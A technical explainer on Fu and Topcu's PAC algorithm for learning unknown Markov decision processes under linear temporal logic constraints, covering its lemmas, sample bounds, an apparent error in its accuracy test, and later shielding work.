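# Fu and Topcu's PAC algorithm for learning unknown Markov decision processes under temporal logic specifications

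## Satisfying a temporal logic specification in an unknown environment

In robotics and control theory, a temporal logic specification states precisely what a machine must do over its whole running time, such as which places it must keep visiting and which it must never enter. Meeting the specification is harder when the probabilities that the machine's actions will succeed are unknown. For example, a robot on a ten-by-ten grid of pavement, grass, gravel and sand must patrol three of the cells forever and never enter an unsafe one. When it heads north, it usually reaches the next cell north but sometimes slips to the northeast or northwest. The move succeeds with a probability between 0.9 and 0.95 on pavement and between 0.75 and 0.80 on sand, but the robot starts without any of this information.

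The example comes from Fu and Topcu's *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (2014). Jie Fu, now at the University of Florida, and Ufuk Topcu, now at UT Austin, were both at the University of Pennsylvania when they presented it at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in Berkeley. They set out to prove that an agent can learn the missing probabilities by acting, using resources that grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. They also wanted to show that the agent ends up with a way of behaving whose chance of meeting the specification is, with high probability, close to the best possible.

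Reinforcement learning is the more usual way to set a learning agent a task. The agent tries to maximise a numerical reward, which someone has to write. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, point out that a reward which misses the designer's intent can teach the agent behaviour nobody wanted, and that this is why researchers turned to formal languages for stating the objective.

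### The model and the logic

Fu and Topcu model the robot and its terrain as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a finite set Q of states (here, the cells), a finite set Σ of actions, and, for every state q, action σ and state q′, a probability P(q, σ, q′) that σ takes the agent from q to q′. This probability does not depend on how the agent reached q. A labelling function L gives the basic facts that hold in each state, such as "this cell is unsafe". A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Once the agent commits to a policy, chance alone determines what happens next, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain.

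A three-state example illustrates most of what follows. An agent begins in a cell called "start" and has to visit a cell g again and again. From the start, it can take a short route, which leads to g with probability 0.8 and into a ditch it cannot leave with probability 0.2. It can also take a careful route, which leads to g with probability 0.35, into the ditch with probability 0.05, and back to the start with probability 0.6. Once at g, it can stay as long as it likes. An agent that keeps choosing the careful route eventually reaches g with probability 0.35/(0.35 + 0.05) = 0.875, so the careful route is better, though slower.

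Fu and Topcu state the requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL). In the survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi, Topcu and colleagues trace its use for specifications to a 1977 paper by Pnueli. An LTL formula is true or false of a run, the infinite sequence of labels that the agent passes through. The formula □p ("always p") holds if p is true at every step, and ◇p ("eventually p") holds if p is true now or at some later step. The formula p U q ("p until q") holds if q is true at some step and p is true at every step before it. LTL also has an operator for "at the next step" and the ordinary "and", "or" and "not".

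These operators can be nested. □◇g means that at every step a visit to g still lies ahead, so the run visits g infinitely often. In the reverse order, ◇□g means that from some step onwards the agent is at g and never leaves. No finite stretch of behaviour can settle whether □◇g holds, because an agent that has visited g many times may never return, and one that has not yet visited g may still do so infinitely often.

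The robot's full specification is □◇(R1 ∧ ◇(R2 ∧ ◇R3)) ∧ □¬R4, where R1, R2 and R3 are the cells to patrol and R4 marks the unsafe ones. The first half of the formula requires the robot to visit each of the three cells infinitely often, in any order. The nesting does not fix an order because a robot that keeps returning to all three cells will always visit R2 at some point after any visit to R1, and R3 at some point after that.

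### From an infinite requirement to a set of states to reach

A patrolling robot needs memory because the right move out of a cell can depend on which of the three places it must visit next. A deterministic Rabin automaton provides this memory. It is a finite-state machine, with state set S, that reads the labels of a run one at a time and moves to exactly one next state after each. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs (J, K) of sets of automaton states. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, it visits the states in J only finitely often and some state in K infinitely often.

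Two automaton states suffice for □◇g. The automaton is in the first state whenever the latest label includes g, and in the second otherwise. There is one pair, with J empty and K containing the first state. A requirement such as "eventually stay off the grass for good" uses J, which would contain the automaton state for "just touched grass".

Every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin automaton. Büchi automata are simpler because they have only a single set of states to visit infinitely often. But to cover all of LTL they must be nondeterministic, with several possible next states for the same label, so an agent using one might have to guess its progress through the task. A deterministic automaton avoids this guessing, and Perez and colleagues note that combining one with an MDP leaves the best achievable chance of success unchanged.

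The product MDP combines the MDP with the automaton. Its states are pairs (q, s) of an MDP state and an automaton state. When the agent moves from q to q′, the automaton reads the label of q′ and moves from s to its one successor s′. The product transition has the same probability P(q, σ, q′) as the original, so the product can have up to |Q| × |S| states but adds no new probabilities to learn. A policy that depends only on the current product state is enough to achieve the optimum. In the original MDP, this corresponds to a policy that also keeps track of the automaton's state.

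An end component of the product is a set W of product states, with an action for each, such that these actions never lead out of W and can lead from any state in W to any other. It is accepting if, for some pair (J, K), W contains no state from J and at least one from K. In the three-state example, g with the action of waiting is an accepting end component. The ditch is also an end component, since the agent can stay there forever, but it is not accepting.

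If the agent enters an accepting end component and from then on takes the component's actions, it never leaves. Because W is finite and every state in it is reachable from every other, the agent visits all of them infinitely often, and so satisfies the specification, with probability 1. Conversely, under any policy on the product states, the resulting Markov chain eventually enters, with probability 1, an end component that it never leaves and whose states it keeps revisiting. The run satisfies the specification if that component is accepting and fails otherwise. Successful runs therefore reach an accepting end component with probability 1, so the best chance of satisfying the formula equals the best chance of reaching C, the set of all product states that lie in some accepting end component.

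So the probability that the agent will visit g forever is the probability that it will ever get there, which is 0.875 in the three-state example. Fu and Topcu illustrate this with an eight-state MDP and the specification □◇q3. Its only accepting end component is q3 with the action that keeps the agent there. The maximum probability of success is 1 from q3, 0.5 from q7, 0.22445 from q0, and 0 from q2.

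When the probabilities are known, standard methods compute these values in time polynomial in the size of the product. Finding C requires only the graph of the MDP, which shows the transitions that have non-zero probability. The reduction is still the usual approach in 2026. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, a paper from that year, uses it to turn a learning algorithm for reaching a set of states into one for LTL.

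### The problem Fu and Topcu posed

The state value of a product state v under a policy f, written U^f(v), is the probability of reaching C from v. The optimal state value U*(v) is the highest value any policy achieves. An agent sees only finitely many steps, so Fu and Topcu also define a T-step state value U^f(v, T), the probability of reaching C within T steps.

A policy's T-step value and its eventual value can rank policies differently. In the three-state example, the short route has a value of 0.8 after one step, while the careful route has 0.35. The careful route overtakes it at the fifth step, with 0.807, and then approaches 0.875. A learner that plans too few steps ahead will choose the wrong route. The horizon T therefore has to be long enough that, from every state, the optimal policy's T-step value is within ε/3 of its eventual value, where ε is the total error the user accepts.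 With ε = 0.03, the example needs T = 9.

Problem 1 in the paper gives an MDP with unknown transition probabilities P and the Rabin automaton of an LTL specification. The task is to design an algorithm that, with probability at least 1 − δ, returns a policy f: Q × S → Σ whose T-step value from every product state (q, s) is within ε of the optimal state value. The number of observations, the memory and the computing time must each be bounded by a polynomial in |Q|, |S|, |Σ|, 1/ε, T and 1/δ.

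This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, in which δ bounds the chance that the result is bad and ε bounds how far from optimal a good result can be. The guarantee is demanding because the learned policy must do nearly as well within T steps as the best policy would with unlimited time. In exchange, the resources the algorithm needs may grow with T, and the number of states does not bound T. Dividing the careful route's chances of reaching g and of falling into the ditch by a thousand leaves its eventual success rate at 0.875 but raises T from 9 to more than 11,000.

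### What earlier methods lacked

Methods for temporal logic in unknown systems already existed. In *Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes*, Henriques, Martins and colleagues (2012) sampled runs under a policy that at first chose actions uniformly at random, checked the formula on each run, and then shifted the policy towards the actions that appeared most often in satisfying runs. Because a run must end before it can be checked, they used bounded LTL, where every temporal operator has a step limit. For example, F≤n p means that p becomes true within n transitions. Bounded LTL can express "visit g within a hundred steps", but not □◇g. They also addressed a different question, whether every policy keeps the probability of a bad event below some threshold. Finding a policy that breaks the threshold shows that the answer is no, but failing to find one only raises confidence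 that none exists.

*LTL Robot Motion Control based on Automata Learning of Environmental Dynamics* (Chen, Tůmová and Belta, 2012) addresses endless missions. A robot has to service a request repeatedly, with as little expected time as possible between services, while parts of its surroundings behave in partly unknown ways. The robot infers the patterns in that behaviour, and its policy converges to an optimal one when it has learned them fully. Fu and Topcu objected that learning them fully takes an infinite amount of experience, which leaves it unclear how good the policy is after any given number of steps. They also ruled out a 2012 method by Mao and colleagues that infers a restricted class of MDPs from data, because it assumes independent samples, which an agent does not collect when its current policy determines where it goes next.

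Finite-time guarantees for maximizing reward had existed for more than a decade. Earlier convergence results, such as the one for Q-learning, held only in the limit of infinitely many visits to every state. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm, E³, comes within ε of the best average reward among policies that settle down within T steps. The number of actions it needs is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, T, the number of states and the largest possible reward. They proved a similar result for discounted reward, which counts for less the later it arrives. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, proved the same type of guarantee for average reward with a simpler algorithm. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, group both under the name "PAC-MDP", which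 Fu and Topcu adopted.

Running one of these algorithms unchanged, with a reward of 1 for entering C, can produce the wrong policy because of discounting. If every step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, the short route in the three-state example is worth 0.72 and the careful route about 0.68, so an optimal discounted learner picks the short route, which is less likely to satisfy the specification. Giving a reward of 1 for each step spent in C and maximizing the average ranks the routes correctly. But Brafman and Tennenholtz score a policy by its return from the worst starting state, and every policy has a return of zero from the ditch, so every policy meets their guarantee trivially. They wrote that their results are mainly of interest where every state is reachable from every other. Reward learners also observe their rewards directly, whereas an agent with an LTL task has to work out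 which states belong to C from the graph of the product.

Fu and Topcu could adopt R-max's way of exploring. The agent plans as if every situation it does not yet know well gave the maximum reward. When it follows such a plan, it either does nearly as well as possible or has a good chance of reaching a situation it still has to learn about.

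## How the algorithm learns and why its final policy is near-optimal

Fu and Topcu's method is a single loop, Algorithm 1. It takes as input the states, actions and labels of the MDP, the Rabin automaton, the accepted error ε, the failure probability δ and the horizon T, but not the transition probabilities. The proof also relies on the graph of the MDP, and Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026), in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, say the method requires complete knowledge of this graph.

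A simpler example than the one with the ditch makes each step easy to check by hand. From a state s, action α leads to a goal g with probability 0.6 and to a trap d with probability 0.4. Action β leads to g with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the agent in s. The agent can never leave g or d, and the specification is □◇g. The optimal policy is to always choose β, which succeeds with probability 1, compared with 0.6 for choosing α.

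### The learning loop

At each step, the agent takes an action σ in a state q and reaches a state q′, and the algorithm adds one to its count for that transition. The estimated probability of the transition is the share of attempts at σ in q that ended in q′. If the agent has tried σ in q 1,000 times and reached q′ 612 times, the estimate is 0.612. The agent's policy affects how often it tries σ in q, but not the probability of reaching each next state when it does. The algorithm can therefore learn from whatever the agent does and doesn't need independently drawn runs.

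An MDP state q becomes known when the estimates for all its actions pass an accuracy test with tolerance η = ε/(3NT), where N is the number of MDP states. The automaton's transitions are known in advance, so once q is known, every product state that contains q is known too.

The algorithm plans on a smaller model that keeps the known product states and merges all the unknown ones into a single sink state. Every transition from a known state to an unknown one leads to the sink, and no action leads out of it. Fu and Topcu add the pair (∅, {sink}) to the acceptance condition, so a run that reaches the sink counts as a success. At the start, no state is known, so the model contains only the sink.

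The algorithm then uses value iteration to find the best T-step policy in this model. Let u_k(v) be the best chance of success from v within k steps. It is 1 if v is the sink or belongs to C, the set of states in accepting end components. For any other state, u_0(v) = 0, and

u_k(v) = max over σ of the sum, over successors v′, of (estimated probability of v′) × u_{k−1}(v′).

In the example, with all three states known and the estimates exact, u_1(s) is the larger of 0.6 for α and 0.5 for β, so a one-step plan takes α. With two steps, the agent can try β first and take α if β fails. This gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and β becomes the better first move.

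The agent follows the computed policy until another state becomes known. The algorithm plans again only when this happens, so it updates the policy at most |Q| times. If the agent seems stuck or has reached C, it sometimes restarts from a random state, because otherwise it could spend the rest of its time in g. When all states are known, the algorithm plans once more in the full learned model and returns the resulting policy. This policy brings the agent to C, and from there the agent follows the actions of the accepting end component it has entered.

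Fu and Topcu do not explain how to turn the plan that value iteration produces into a policy of the promised form Q × S → Σ. Such a policy always takes the same action in the same product state, and their proofs concern policies of this kind. But the plan can also depend on how many steps remain, as Kearns and Singh point out for their own algorithm. In the example with T = 7, the plan is to try β up to six times and α on the last step, which succeeds with probability 0.994, against 0.992 for β throughout. The guarantee still holds if the agent follows the plan and counts its steps, because the plan does at least as well in the learned model as any policy that ignores the step count, and the error bounds below apply to both.

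### Why the agent explores

In Kearns and Singh's E³, the agent explicitly chooses whether to explore. When it reaches a known state, it computes one policy for collecting reward among the known states and another for leaving them. It follows the first if that policy's return is close enough to the best achievable, and otherwise the second. Algorithm 1 computes only one policy, the one most likely to reach C or the sink, so reaching an unexplored state counts the same as reaching the goal.

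The table shows the effect in the example, with T = 7 and exact estimates. It compares always choosing α with always choosing β.

| Known states | Value of α in the planning model | Value of β in the planning model | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1 | 0.992 | α |
| s and g | 1 | 0.992 | α |
| s and d | 0.6 | 0.992 | β |
| s, g and d | 0.6 | 0.992 | β |

While d is unknown, α has a value of 1 because both of its outcomes count as success. The agent keeps taking α and falling into the trap until d is known. The value of α then drops to 0.6, and the agent switches to β.

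The guarantee covers the final policy but not the agent's behavior while it learns. In the patrol task, a visit to an unexplored unsafe cell counts as a success in the planning model, even though the specification forbids it, so the agent may discover that the cell is unsafe by entering it. The method therefore suits a simulator, or a robot that can survive its mistakes.

Perez and colleagues use the same accepting sink in their later algorithm, but they mark each action in a state as known or unknown separately, as Brafman and Tennenholtz do in R-max. An untried action in a familiar state then leads to the sink in the planning model, so the agent tends to choose it. In Algorithm 1, a state stays unknown until all its actions are known, and until then the planning model gives no reason to prefer any of them. Fu and Topcu do not specify how the agent should choose an action in such a state.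 Kearns and Singh's rule for the same situation, which is to take the action tried least often so far, would work here too.

### How errors in the probabilities affect the values

The proof first bounds the error in a policy's value caused by small errors in the transition probabilities. Lemma 1 applies when the learned and true models have the same graph, and therefore the same set C, and every learned transition probability is within η of the true one. Then, for every policy and starting state, the T-step values in the two models differ by at most ε/3.

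The proof replaces the true model with the learned one a step at a time. For a fixed policy, let M_i be the process that uses the learned probabilities for the first i steps and the true ones for the rest, so that M_0 is the true process and M_T is the learned one. The values of M_0 and M_T differ by at most the sum of the T differences in value between consecutive processes.

Neighbours M_i and M_{i+1} differ only in step i + 1. Under both, the agent has the same chance of being in any given state before that step and the same chance of reaching C from any given state after it. The step has at most N possible outcomes. The probability of each outcome differs by at most η between the two, and the chance of reaching C from each is at most 1. So the values of the two neighbours differ by at most Nη = ε/(3T), and the T differences add up to at most ε/3.

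In the example with ε = 0.03 and T = 7, η is 0.03/(3 × 3 × 7), or about 0.00048. Suppose the learned probability that β reaches g is too low by η. An error in one step matters only if the agent misses g in all six other steps, which happens with probability about 1/64. Each replacement changes the value by about η/64, and all seven together change it by about 0.00005, well below the lemma's bound of 0.01.

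Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found a general source of such slack. They prove an optimal bound for discounted reward, but the central idea also applies here. If the probabilities of the N outcomes are off by at most η each, the true and learned distributions share at least 1 − Nη/2 of their probability. After T steps they still share at least (1 − Nη/2)^T, so the values can differ by at most 1 − (1 − Nη/2)^T. In the example this is 0.005, half of what Lemma 1 allows. When errors are small, a tolerance nearly twice as loose as Fu and Topcu's would support the same guarantee. Adding up the errors step by step is also loose when they are large, because the sum can exceed 1, the most that two probabilities can differ by.

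Earlier versions of the simulation lemma had even looser bounds. Kearns and Singh proved the original lemma for rewards and needed an accuracy of order (ε/(NT))² when the largest possible return is 1. Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced the step-by-step replacement and used it to remove the square.

Lemma 1 compares two fixed models, and chance affects only whether the estimates are accurate. The same estimates apply at all T steps, so the confidence does not shrink to (1 − δ)^T as the horizon grows. But all the estimates must be accurate at once, and Fu and Topcu define a known state by applying the confidence level 1 − δ to each transition separately, which does not by itself give 1 − δ for all of them together. Perez and colleagues account for this by dividing δ by the number of state-action pairs.

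### What planning in the learned model costs

Suppose the learned model is accurate to η everywhere. Let f be the best T-step policy in the learned model and h the best T-step policy in the true one. Lemma 2 bounds the loss from using f in place of h:

- By Lemma 1, the true value of f is at least its learned value minus ε/3.
- The learned value of f is at least the learned value of h, because f is the best policy in the learned model.
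- By Lemma 1 again, the learned value of h is at least its true value minus ε/3.

So f does at most 2ε/3 worse than h in the true MDP. The error counts twice because the learned model's estimates may be both too high for f and too low for h. Lobel and Parr derive the same factor of two for discounted reward.

### Near-optimal now, or likely to explore

Lemma 3 applies while some states are still unknown. Assume for now that the probabilities for the known states are exact, and let f be the best T-step policy in the planning model with its sink. Then for any x between 0 and 1 and any known starting state, either f's T-step value in the real MDP is within x of the best possible T-step value, or an agent that follows f for T steps visits an unknown state outside C with probability at least x, or both.

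The proof uses the fact that the sink never lowers a policy's value. A run that stays among known states has the same probability and outcome in both models, while a run that enters an unknown state counts as a success in the planning model, whatever would have followed in reality. The planning value of f is therefore at least as high as the best real value. If f's real value is more than x below that best value, it is also more than x below f's planning value. This gap can only come from runs that reached the sink but would not have reached C in time, and each of these runs visits an unknown state outside C.

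In the example with s and g known, the agent chooses α, which has a planning value of 1 and a real value of 0.6. The best 7-step value with a fixed action in s is 0.992, so α's real value falls short by 0.392. α leads to the unknown state d with probability 0.4, which is slightly more than the shortfall.

In practice the agent plans with estimates. By the same reasoning as in Lemmas 1 and 2, this can lower the value by another 2ε/3 and the chance of reaching an unknown state by up to ε/3. With x larger than ε/3, the agent still either does nearly as well as possible or has a definite chance of collecting a useful observation. It needs only a limited number of these observations, so it cannot do badly for long. Lemma 3 does not guarantee visits to unknown states inside C, but once the agent is in such a state, it can use the actions of the accepting end component to return there until the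 state is known.

The stopping rule does not fully match this argument. Under Lemma 3, the agent may settle on a near-optimal policy that never visits the remaining unknown states. Algorithm 1 does not check for this and continues until every state is known, so it depends on random restarts to reach those states. In proving the theorem, Fu and Topcu derive their polynomial bound for the case in which the agent keeps exploring. Perez and colleagues instead stop learning once the current policy cannot reach anything unknown within T steps of the initial state. Their algorithm can therefore ignore irrelevant parts of the environment, but its guarantee holds only from the initial state, whereas Fu and Topcu's holds from every state.

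### The theorem and the role of the horizon

Once all states are known, only the finite horizon remains to be accounted for. By the choice of T, the optimal policy's T-step value is within ε/3 of U*(v), its eventual value. The best T-step policy h does at least as well within T steps, and by Lemma 2 the returned policy f loses at most 2ε/3 compared with h. Together these give Theorem 1:

U^f(v, T) ≥ U*(v) − 2ε/3 − ε/3 = U*(v) − ε,

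for every product state v, with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper's own statement has 3ϵ in place of ε, because its internal parameter ϵ is a third of the error the user accepts. The chance of reaching C can only grow after step T, so the policy's eventual success rate is also within ε of the optimum.

For ε = 0.03, the horizon T in the example must be long enough that always choosing β fails with probability at most 0.01. The shortest such horizon is T = 7, since 0.5^6 is about 0.016 and 0.5^7 is about 0.008. The algorithm then returns β as the action in s, with a 7-step value of 0.992, which is within 0.03 of the optimal value of 1. If the user had set T = 1, the algorithm would have returned α and succeeded 60% of the time. More data would not have helped, because α is the better choice when the agent has only one step.

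The example also shows that the tolerance is conservative. Even if the learned probability that β reaches g were 0.2 instead of 0.5, β's 7-step value in the learned model would be 0.79, and the algorithm would still choose it over α. This proof method requires an accuracy of 0.00048 because it must cover every MDP of this size, including those where two policies are almost equally good and errors build up over many steps.

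Researchers still reduce unbounded tasks to a finite horizon. Asadi and colleagues do this for two-player games, using a parameter that measures the expected number of steps to the target. If this number is small, they can replace "eventually" with "within a fixed number of steps" while losing little accuracy.

### Why the automaton's size does not affect the accuracy

The N in η = ε/(3NT) counts only the states of the original MDP. The automaton is deterministic and allows only one next automaton state for each q′, so an action in a product state has at most N possible outcomes, however large the automaton is. The proof of Lemma 1 uses this bound. If N counted product states, a complicated specification would require extremely accurate probabilities, because the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula it represents and the product MDP grows with it.

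Since the product adds no new probabilities, observations also carry over from one stage of the task to another. If the robot slips on gravel on its way to R1, that observation is just as useful for crossing gravel on the way to R3. Perez and colleagues, however, treat the product as an ordinary MDP. The tolerance in their proof is ε divided by the number of states and by their own time parameter, so it shrinks as the automaton grows.

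A larger automaton still makes planning slower, because value iteration has to go through all the product states and the algorithm has to search their graph for accepting end components. The specification can also affect the accuracy indirectly, by lengthening T. Suppose g in the example led back to s, and the agent had to visit g three times instead of once. With β, its chance of success from s would come within 0.01 of the eventual value after 16 steps instead of 7. The MDP would still have three states, but the longer horizon would cut η to less than half its value.

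## How many observations the guarantee costs

The smaller η is, the more often the agent has to try each action. Fu and Topcu prove that the number of steps is at most polynomial in |Q|, |Σ|, T, 1/ε and 1/δ, with at most |Q| policy updates. They don't write out the polynomial, but their proof gives enough detail to estimate it.

The missing ingredient is a bound on how fast estimates improve. If an agent tries an action n times, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed share of some outcome is off by more than η to 2·exp(−2nη²). To bring this chance down to δ, the agent needs

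n = ln(2/δ) / (2η²)

tries. With η = ε/(3NT), n grows as N²T²/ε². There are N|Σ| combinations of state and action. While the agent's policy is still poor, Lemma 3 gives it a chance of order ε of making a useful observation within T steps. Multiplying these together gives roughly N³|Σ|T³/ε³ steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. Brafman and Tennenholtz do write out the number of tries in R-max. It grows as (NT/ε)³ because they use a cruder form of the same kind of inequality.

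### What the best current methods need

Learning theorists have since greatly reduced the number of observations needed for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that about SAH³/ε² episodes, or SAH⁴/ε² transitions, are enough, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better in their setting, where each step can earn a reward of up to 1 and the transition probabilities can change from one step to the next.

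Fu and Topcu's problem is easier because the probabilities stay the same throughout and a run earns at most 1 in total, for reaching C. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest current result, which requires about SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε episodes, however long the episodes are. The first term matches the known lower limit, but the second can be much larger. With eight states, two actions and ε = 0.01, the first term is 160,000 and the second is about 13 billion. For the same numbers of states and actions, the first is larger only when ε is below about 0.0000001.

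These rates cannot directly replace Fu and Topcu's bound because they apply to a given episode length and to the states in which episodes start, whereas Fu and Topcu compare their policy with the best eventual success rate from every state. If an algorithm treated the product MDP as an ordinary MDP, S would also have to be the number of product states.

Almost all PAC bounds for reinforcement learning depend on ε in the same way, though. Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give upper and lower bounds that both grow as 1/ε². Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, finds the same growth in nearly every bound he surveys, while the confidence adds a factor of only log(1/δ). The bounds grow as 1/ε² because halving the error of an estimated proportion takes four times as many observations, as in an opinion poll.

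### The two experiments

Fu and Topcu tested the algorithm on their eight-state MDP with δ = 0.05 and T = 15, and reported one run for each of three values of ε. The last column compares the returned policy with the optimal one in the true MDP.

| ε | Steps until every state was known | Computing time | Largest loss in success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55,321 | 7.18 s | 0.00445 |
| 0.02 | 136,403 | 17.73 s | 0 |
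| 0.01 | 274,968 | 35.12 s | 0 |

The loss in the first run comes from one wrong choice in q0, where the policy takes α (success probability 0.22) instead of β (0.22445). In the longest run, the agent had found the optimal policy by step 204,468 but continued for another 70,500 steps because some of its estimates had not yet passed the accuracy test. Fu and Topcu attribute the small losses to the looseness of Lemma 1.

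The second experiment, the patrol on the ten-by-ten grid, used ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and T = 50. All states became known after 155,089 steps, which would take a real robot 43 hours at one step per second. The computation took 1,593 seconds, mostly to search the product's graph for accepting end components. The final policy was optimal.

The algorithm updated the policy only four times on the grid, once for each type of terrain. This suggests that the program pooled its observations, so that crossing one sandy cell also provided data about all the others. Pooling makes sense here, but it requires knowing which cells share a terrain and assuming that they behave identically, neither of which Theorem 1 assumes. Without pooling, 155,089 steps would average about 600 tries for each action in each of the 64 cells inside the walls.

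Four successful runs are weak evidence of a 95% success rate, because an algorithm that failed half the time would still succeed in all four one time in sixteen. Fu and Topcu report no repeated trials that would show how often the returned policy misses its target, and no results from other methods on the same tasks. They describe comparisons with other methods as current work.

### An error in the accuracy test

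The step counts in the table grew roughly as 1/ε, since multiplying them by ε gives nearly the same number each time (2,766, 2,728 and 2,750). Going from ε = 0.05 to ε = 0.01 multiplied the number of steps by about five, whereas growth of 1/ε² would have multiplied it by 25.

The cause is Definition 8 in the preprint, which sets the test for a known state. After n tries of an action, the estimated probability p of an outcome has variance

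Var = p(1 − p)/(n + 1).

Under Definition 8, the estimate is acceptable when k × Var ≤ η, where k is the critical value for the chosen confidence level, about 1.96 for 95%. But the margin of error in a confidence interval is k times the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. When the variance is 0.0001, the standard deviation is 0.01, which is 100 times larger. The variance also shrinks as 1/n, while the standard deviation shrinks only as 1/√n, which explains the 1/ε growth. An error only in the text would not have affected the step counts, so the program very probably used the variance too.

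The eight-state run with ε = 0.01 shows how much this matters. There η = 0.01/(3 × 8 × 15), or about 0.000028. The variance is largest at p = 0.5, where the three possible tests require the following:

- Definition 8 as written is satisfied after about 17,640 tries of an action.
- The same test with the standard deviation takes about 1.2 billion.
- Hoeffding's inequality, which does not rely on the estimates following a normal distribution, takes about 2.4 billion.

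The whole run had 274,968 steps. After 17,640 tries, the 95% margin of error at p = 0.5 is about 0.0074, more than 250 times η. With that margin, Lemma 1 bounds the error in a policy's value by 8 × 15 × 0.0074 = 0.89, but the proof requires a bound of 0.0033. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so a bound of 0.89 rules out very little.

If the counts start at zero, the formula also lets an action pass after one try, because every estimate is then exactly 0 or 1 and the variance is 0. Fu and Topcu say the formula is for large counts, but Definition 8 sets no minimum count.

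The grid run took 155,089 steps, too few to meet even Definition 8 as written. The definition's test would need at least 800,000 tries over the four terrains, including about 90,000 on pavement and 300,000 on sand. These figures rest on favourable assumptions: that only the 64 cells inside the walls count as states, that the program pooled all cells of a terrain and all four directions of travel, and that each success probability lay at the most favourable end of its range. The run must therefore have stopped under a looser rule that the paper does not describe.

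Applying δ to each transition separately also needs a correction. If 16 independent estimates are each accurate with probability 0.95, all of them are accurate with probability 0.44. Dividing δ among all 128 conceivable transitions of the eight-state MDP corrects this. It raises Hoeffding's count only from 2.4 billion to 5.5 billion, because the count depends on δ through a logarithm.

The structure of the proof still holds, because Lemmas 1 to 3 assume accurate estimates and do not depend on how the agent recognises them. Replacing Definition 8 with a fixed number of tries from Hoeffding's inequality, and dividing δ among the transitions, keeps the number of observations polynomial. Fu and Topcu also evaluated the learned policies in the true MDPs, so those policies were certainly good. But the runs did not collect enough data to certify them, so a user who did not know the true probabilities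 would have had no valid 95% guarantee.

A valid certificate would have required far more observations than the reported runs suggest. The eight-state example needs 2.4 billion tries for each of 16 combinations of state and action, or 38 billion steps in total. That would take about eight weeks at the speed of the original program, and 1,200 years for a robot making one move per second.

An agent that knows the MDP's graph can avoid some of these observations. The N in η is the number of possible outcomes of an action, which on the grid is at most three, not 64. Using three cuts Hoeffding's count for each action by a factor of about 450, from 1.7 trillion to 3.7 billion. The rest of the excess comes from guarding against the worst possible MDP. Perez and colleagues ran their later algorithm with a full Hoeffding count on a small grid. They saw only optimal policies and suspected that the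 count was needlessly large.

### What the agent does while it learns

Even a valid certificate would cover only the final policy, not the exploration before it. During exploration, the agent has to learn how every state behaves, including the unsafe ones. Without pooling, a robot on the grid would have to try every action in every unsafe cell until the estimates passed the test. For a sandy cell, that means more than 300,000 tries per action, even under Definition 8. With pooling, the robot can learn how unsafe sand behaves by driving over safe sand.

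Once the robot enters an unsafe cell, its run can no longer satisfy □¬R4. The robot keeps exploring anyway, because unknown cells still count as successes in the planning model.

The agent sometimes gets stuck and then depends on random restarts. A restart can happen when the agent reaches C, or when it takes an action that has left it in the same state on every attempt so far. In the second case, the state may be a trap, or the agent may not have seen the way out yet, so the algorithm restarts only with probability p and otherwise keeps trying. The user chooses p, which does not appear in the polynomial bound, although a small p can keep the agent in each trap for a very long time.

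The rule also misses some traps. Suppose the agent enters a pair of cells where every action moves it from one to the other. If the pair is not accepting, neither condition for a restart holds, because no action leaves the agent in place. It would go back and forth forever while the rest of the MDP stayed unknown. Restarting after every T steps would solve this. Either kind of restart is trivial in a simulator, but someone has to return a physical robot to its starting position.

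Topcu later worked on shields, which deal with the safety problem more directly. A shield stands between the learning agent and its environment, and *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as a system that corrects actions that would violate an LTL specification. Topcu and six colleagues wrote *Shield synthesis*, one of the works that *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) builds on.

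On the grid, a strict shield can be built from the graph alone. If there is an unsafe cell to the northeast, the robot might slip into it when heading north, so the shield forbids that move. The robot then never enters an unsafe cell, provided it starts somewhere from which it can always avoid them. However, it may no longer be able to pass between two unsafe cells to reach a place it has to patrol. A probabilistic shield also allows actions whose risk is low enough, but calculating the risk normally requires the transition probabilities, which Fu and Topcu's agent lacks.

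Researchers were still working on this gap in 2026. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known graph and unknown probabilities, as Fu and Topcu do. The method estimates the probabilities while the agent explores, and it computes the shield from those estimates. The shield can be very cautious at first and relaxes as the estimates improve. The difficulties the paper addresses include when to recompute the shield and how much exploration to give up for safety.

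*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accounts for the uncertainty explicitly. Its method learns a range of plausible transition probabilities with a PAC guarantee, builds a shield that allows for the whole range, and only then trains the agent. It needs either the graph or a lower limit on the non-zero transition probabilities. The experiments compare this shield with one built from plain estimates, the kind Algorithm 1 keeps. Agents behind the plain-estimate shield often earned high rewards, but that shield had no guarantee and could let them behave unsafely. The robust shield does not protect the agent from the start either, because the data for the learned model must be collected before the shield exists.

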